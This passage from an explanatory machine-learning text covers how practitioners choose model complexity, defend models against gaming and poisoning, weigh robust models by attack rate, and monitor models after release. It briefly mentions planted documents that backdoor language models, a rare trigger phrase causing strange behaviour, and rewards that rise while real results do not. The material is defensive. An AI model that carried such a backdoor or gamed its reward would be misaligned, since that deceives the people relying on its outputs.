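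Paren argues that varied data slows training even when the number of steps grows with the data. On 22-bit parities, the transformer reached a training accuracy of 90.4% with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, despite taking ten times as many steps. This is weaker evidence, because the network trained on 24,000 examples had a test accuracy of only 59.7%. Much of its training accuracy must have come from memorising examples, which gets harder when there are more of them. The network trained on 240,000 examples had a higher test accuracy of 70.2%.

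When the parity was short, the transformer was less likely than the plain network to memorise wrong labels and more likely to learn the underlying rule. The plain network coped better with long parities but often overfitted the wrong labels. Paren also combined five easy parities, each right 60% of the time, with a harder one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they mostly failed to use the harder rule once it had 10 or more bits, much as simplicity bias would predict. With new examples in every batch, the plain network improved, but the transformer often did worse.

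These differences may not come from the design alone. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and it trained with a smaller step size and more regularisation.

When Paren doubled the transformer's width setting and number of training steps and increased the data from 8,000 examples to 240,000, the model learned parity less well than before. It did better with 80,000 examples when Paren used only a tenth of them for the first 90% of training and all of them for the rest.

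## How practitioners choose how complex a model should be

Training loss shows engineers when a network has diverged or is learning nothing, and error on held-out data shows when it is overfitting. Neither measure reveals gaming, so practitioners who expect it need further tests before they choose a model.

### Raising capacity step by step

Practitioners often start with a simple baseline, such as logistic regression or a shallow decision tree, and compare every later model with it. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the features, and its depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one case. Practitioners then raise the capacity, with deeper trees, more features or a larger network, for as long as the error on held-out data keeps falling by more than chance would explain.

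Suppose decision trees of depth 2, 4, 8 and 16 have errors of 14.0%, 10.3%, 10.0% and 11.5% on 2,000 held-out examples. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so there is little reason to prefer depth 8 to depth 4. With neural networks, the error may rise and then fall again as the model grows, so one much larger model is worth trying before stopping.

When data are scarce, practitioners use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, and test on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested on every part, then average the five errors.

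The type of data gives some idea of how complex the chosen model will be. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, but that boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, generally beat them on data in tables. Additive models, which compute a separate curve for each feature and add them up, remain competitive on small tables.

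Such generalisations do not identify the best model for a particular dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen easily inspected methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked fairly consistently, and the dataset's characteristics helped to predict which would do best. When the task was to choose between two classes, there was no stable ranking, and measures of the dataset's complexity did not help to predict the best method. A practitioner with a classification task therefore has to try several methods.

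When a few candidate models have similar held-out errors, practitioners test them on data from someone trying to game them, then monitor the chosen model after release.

### Why cross-validation cannot reveal gaming

Cross-validation estimates the average of

loss(f(x), y)

over cases from before anyone had a reason to respond to the model f. After release, the average that matters is

loss(f(x + Δ), y)

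where Δ is the change that people or programs make to the features because of f. No way of splitting the old data reveals Δ, because nobody had yet seen f. More data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

Cross-validation can therefore pick the wrong model. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation of retraining, it would have chosen the first rule over the manipulation-aware one, even though the first rule failed as soon as people responded.

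Poisoned data can pass cross-validation too. If an attacker scatters 500 planted examples through the data, each part in five-fold cross-validation contains about 100 of them. A model that learns the planted pattern from four parts will also predict the planted examples in the fifth, so learning the pattern lowers the measured error.

Testing for gaming requires new data from attacks on each finished candidate model, because inputs that fool one model may not fool another. A lender can pay people to try to raise their scores, as the researchers in Nairobi did, and a security team can run a program that searches for harmful changes to inputs within a stated limit. Engineers can optimise against a reward model or a learned simulator for a while, then check the results with people or in the real environment. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since a stronger one might succeed.

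### Hard limits and penalties

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives three options for an analyst whose model overfits: strengthen the penalty on complexity, set an explicit limit, or switch to a simpler kind of model. A limit might allow a decision tree at most four levels. A penalty counts each extra level against the tree but permits it if the error falls enough.

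If only accuracy matters, a penalty on complexity is usually safer than a hard limit. If the real pattern takes five questions to capture, a tree limited to four cannot represent it, however much data there is. This is essentially Wilson's case for flexible models with a preference for simplicity. Hard limits can also be slow to optimise. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train.

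A hard limit on which features a model uses guards against gaming more reliably than a penalty, because faking an omitted feature has no effect. If a penalty only lowers the feature's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, an attacker can get the same result by changing the feature five times as much. Practitioners can also limit the feature's values. With a weight of 0.5 and values cut off at 0 and 10, the feature can add at most 5 points to the score.

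In an article for the digital bank Nubank, Almeida recommends several ways to limit models that make instant decisions about loans and card payments. A bank can drop a vulnerable feature, replace it with older information from a trusted source, or group its values into broad bands. Small changes within a band have no effect, but an attacker who works out where a boundary is can gain a lot by barely crossing it.

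Almeida also suggests adding random noise to the vulnerable features in the training data, which acts as a penalty on those features alone. In linear regression, if a feature has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the others, adding noise with variance s² divides its weight by 1 + s², so noise with a variance of 1 halves the weight. An ordinary penalty doesn't depend on how easily people can fake a feature, so it makes sense to put hard limits on those they can fake and an ordinary penalty on the rest.

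### When a simple model is accurate enough

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that practitioners can often choose a simple model without losing accuracy if the outcomes are noisy. Most data about people are noisy. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on later events that no feature records. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin reasons that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

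*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) made this argument precise, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains it geometrically. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a small distance, meaning that the two make nearly the same predictions. If the set of good models is large enough to contain four separate neighbourhoods with that distance as their radius, it contains at least four simple models, but if it is too small to contain even one neighbourhood, it may contain no simple models.

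Noise enlarges the set by blurring the differences between models. If every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, a model with error e on the correct labels has an error on the noisy ones of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With label noise ρ at 0.2, errors of 5% and 8% become 23% and 24.8%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. The measured errors also vary more by chance, which makes the gap harder to detect. When Semenova and colleagues added label noise to real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. They acknowledge that their evidence for the link between noise and the number of good models is mostly experimental.

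Rudin learned this from a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers who could read the simple model also helped find faults in the data, which made the predictions more accurate. Rudin also quotes Bruce Hoadley, a designer of credit scores at Fair Isaac, whose additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman considered this result an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data.

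*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that practitioners first run many different algorithms on their own data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the harder search for a sparse model is probably worthwhile.

The argument does not apply to tasks with little noise. In image recognition, for example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin agrees that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language.

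A model's accuracy when nobody is gaming it doesn't show how easy it is to attack. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that a sparse decision tree reveals little about its training data, but that short lists of rules are easy to attack. Suppose a fraud filter's first rule approves any payment from an account more than five years old. An attacker who buys such an account gets every payment approved, whatever the other rules are.

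Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping some of the other good models as spares and switching to one after an attack. A spare helps only if its predictions differ from the first model's on the attacked inputs. If the first model is wrong on 60% of those inputs and the spare gives a different answer on only 10%, the spare is wrong on at least 50%. In their experiments, the trees whose predictions differed most from the attacked tree's were generally the least affected by the attack.

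### A break-even attack rate

Suppose a practitioner has to choose between two models. Model A is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and 60% of attacked ones, and model B is wrong on 8% and 30%. If a share q of all inputs are attacks, the error rates are

model A: 0.05(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.05 + 0.55q

model B: 0.08(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.08 + 0.22q

These are equal when 0.33q = 0.03, so q is 1/11, or about 9%.

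| Share of inputs attacked | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| 9.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 12.4% |

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly. If a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the models break even when

0.03(1 − q) = 0.30kq

When k is 10, model B is better once about 1% of inputs are attacks, and this threshold falls to about 0.1% when k is 100. A bank that loses far more to a fraudster than to an ordinary defaulter may therefore want the robust model even if attacks are rare.

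Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) make a similar calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is worthwhile when the accuracy it gives up is less than the attack rate times the ordinary model's accuracy. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and an attack rate of 1%, the robust model's accuracy must be above 94.05%. Their formula gives a break-even attack rate of 3.2% for models A and B, instead of 9%, because both assumptions favour the robust model.

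Raff and colleagues recommend estimating the attack rate by carefully checking a random sample of decisions. If 32 random decisions include no attacks, the rate is below 9% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 decisions with no attacks. This works only if the auditors can recognise an attack. The rate can also rise after release, as more people learn that a model is easy to fool.

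### Defences outside the model

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or there are cheaper defences outside the model. Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy and can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Attackers who know everything about a model often have easier options than fooling it. For example, someone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could alter the patient's record instead. Evasion by outsiders who know less is realistic, but in tests that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

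In one of the eight case studies by Raff and colleagues, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. The researchers would have had users register in person and given each a cryptographic key. In another case, outsiders extracted trusted text strings from the antivirus program Cylance and added them to malicious files, much as spammers add good words to their emails. A robust model was one of the few workable defences in that case, because anyone could install the program and study it.

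Other defences make attacks slower or more expensive. A company can require a credit card to sign up, or retrain its model every quarter so that attackers have to start again. Almeida suggests limiting customers to one insurance application a month, or waiting some hours before announcing a decision. Under the monthly limit, an attack that needs 1,000 attempts would take 83 years with one account, or one month with 1,000 accounts. Both the limit and the delay also inconvenience honest customers.

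Raff and colleagues' risk ratings are their own judgements about an average company. They rate poisoning as unrealistic, partly because a company can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, which exposes any later change. But a signature does not help if the attacker wrote the document before anyone collected it, as with the planted documents that put backdoors into language models.

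Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They expect more companies to need robust models eventually, because once a company has fixed the weaknesses that are easier to exploit, its model becomes the easiest target.

### Monitoring after release

Almeida advises practitioners to find out which features matter most, which of them users control, and which values raise or lower the score. In one example, a model's estimate of heart disease risk rises sharply from about age 54. If an insurer gave benefits to people at high risk and let them report their own age, some would learn to overstate it.

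Alerts should track decisions as well as scores. If 2% of loan applicants raise their scores from 0.49 to 0.51 and the threshold is 0.50, the average score rises by only 0.0004, but the approval rate rises by two percentage points. Almeida gives the example of an alert that goes off when the share of card purchases refused in the past six hours is more than 20% below the same figure a week earlier. Monitoring each feature's highest and lowest values, and each customer group separately, can reveal attacks that an overall average hides.

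When an alert is genuine, the bank can temporarily tighten the threshold, stop automatic approvals or switch to a backup model without the vulnerable feature. Almeida considers frequent retraining the only sustainable defence at scale, because fixing each exploit by hand makes a system hard to maintain. This advice is based on experience, not measurements. Lowd and Meek's results with spam filters support it, but retraining worked for the simulated lender only when it kept its old data, and attackers can also plant examples in the new data.

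### Whether to publish the rule

People need to know how a model works to contest its decisions, but the same knowledge can help them game it. In 2016, Ghani described this problem in work with school districts and police departments. One model predicted which students might not graduate on time. The districts did not want teachers to see how it worked, because a teacher worried about being judged on the number of high-risk students could inflate those students' maths grades. That would lower their risk scores, but the students would probably still not graduate.

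The police departments had simple warning rules. For example, an officer with more than three uses of force in 90 days had to meet a supervisor. Some departments complained that officers could easily game such rules. An officer close to the limit can be careful for a few days until the earlier incidents no longer count. The officer behaves well during those days, but the supervisor never learns of the problem.

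Secrecy is meant to prevent gaming, which makes predictions worse, as it did in Nairobi, so that help goes to the wrong people and real warnings get lost. The case for openness is that these models affect important parts of people's lives, and that experts and officials need to understand a model before they can trust it or notice its mistakes. Hardt and colleagues also point out that secrecy may not last. People who apply repeatedly are best placed to work out a secret rule, so secrecy can leave first-time applicants at a disadvantage.

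Ghani favours openness and suggests choosing features that people can improve only by doing the right thing, such as using less unjustified force. Another suggestion is to replace a student's grade with a percentile within the class, which stays the same if the teacher adds ten points to every grade. But the teacher could still raise only the weakest students' grades, and percentiles would hide a real improvement by the whole class. Ghani admits that more complicated features can make a model harder to understand, and suggests explaining decisions by comparing them with similar cases.

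Publishing several models carries the further risk that someone could use them together to reconstruct the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained decision trees on 100 records and tried to reconstruct the records from the trees. The reconstruction became more accurate as they used more trees, especially when the trees' predictions differed.

Whether to publish a model depends largely on what people would do to raise their scores. If they can do so only by repaying debts or using less force, publishing does good. If they can easily fake the features, the designer should replace those features or reduce their weights before publishing. Secrecy is easiest to defend for card fraud, where even a delay saves money and thieves have the most to gain from knowing the rule. Customers whose payments the filter blocks still need a way to appeal.

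### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have different causes. High training error, for example, can mean that a model has too little capacity or that training has failed, and adding layers may make a training failure worse. Practitioners should therefore run a quick test to find the cause before changing a model's complexity.

| Symptom | Diagnostic test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High error on both training and held-out data | Train a larger model and see whether the training error falls | More capacity or better features |
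| A deeper network has a higher training error than a shallower one | Compare the two on the same data with several step sizes | Residual connections |
| The training loss suddenly jumps | Restart from a saved copy with a smaller step size, and record the attention scores | A smaller step size, or clipping if the scores are growing |
| Training is stable but no better than guessing | Try a shorter version of the task | Labels for intermediate steps |
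| Low training error but much higher held-out error | Strengthen the penalty or add data, and see whether the gap shrinks | Regularisation, more data or early stopping |
| Good held-out results but failures in a new place | Randomise one feature at a time and see which the model relies on | Training data from more places |
| Small deliberate changes fool the model | Attack the finished model at several strengths | Adversarial training, with enough capacity and early stopping |
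| The reward or simulated return rises but real results do not | Have people, or the real environment, judge a sample | Stop optimising earlier and collect new data where the agent or policy now goes |
| Decisions shift after release although held-out error was low | Compare features before and after release, by group and at the extremes | Limit or remove the features that people are faking, then retrain on old and new data |
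| Strange behaviour after a rare phrase | Retrain without the suspect source and compare | Remove the source and go back to an earlier copy of the data |
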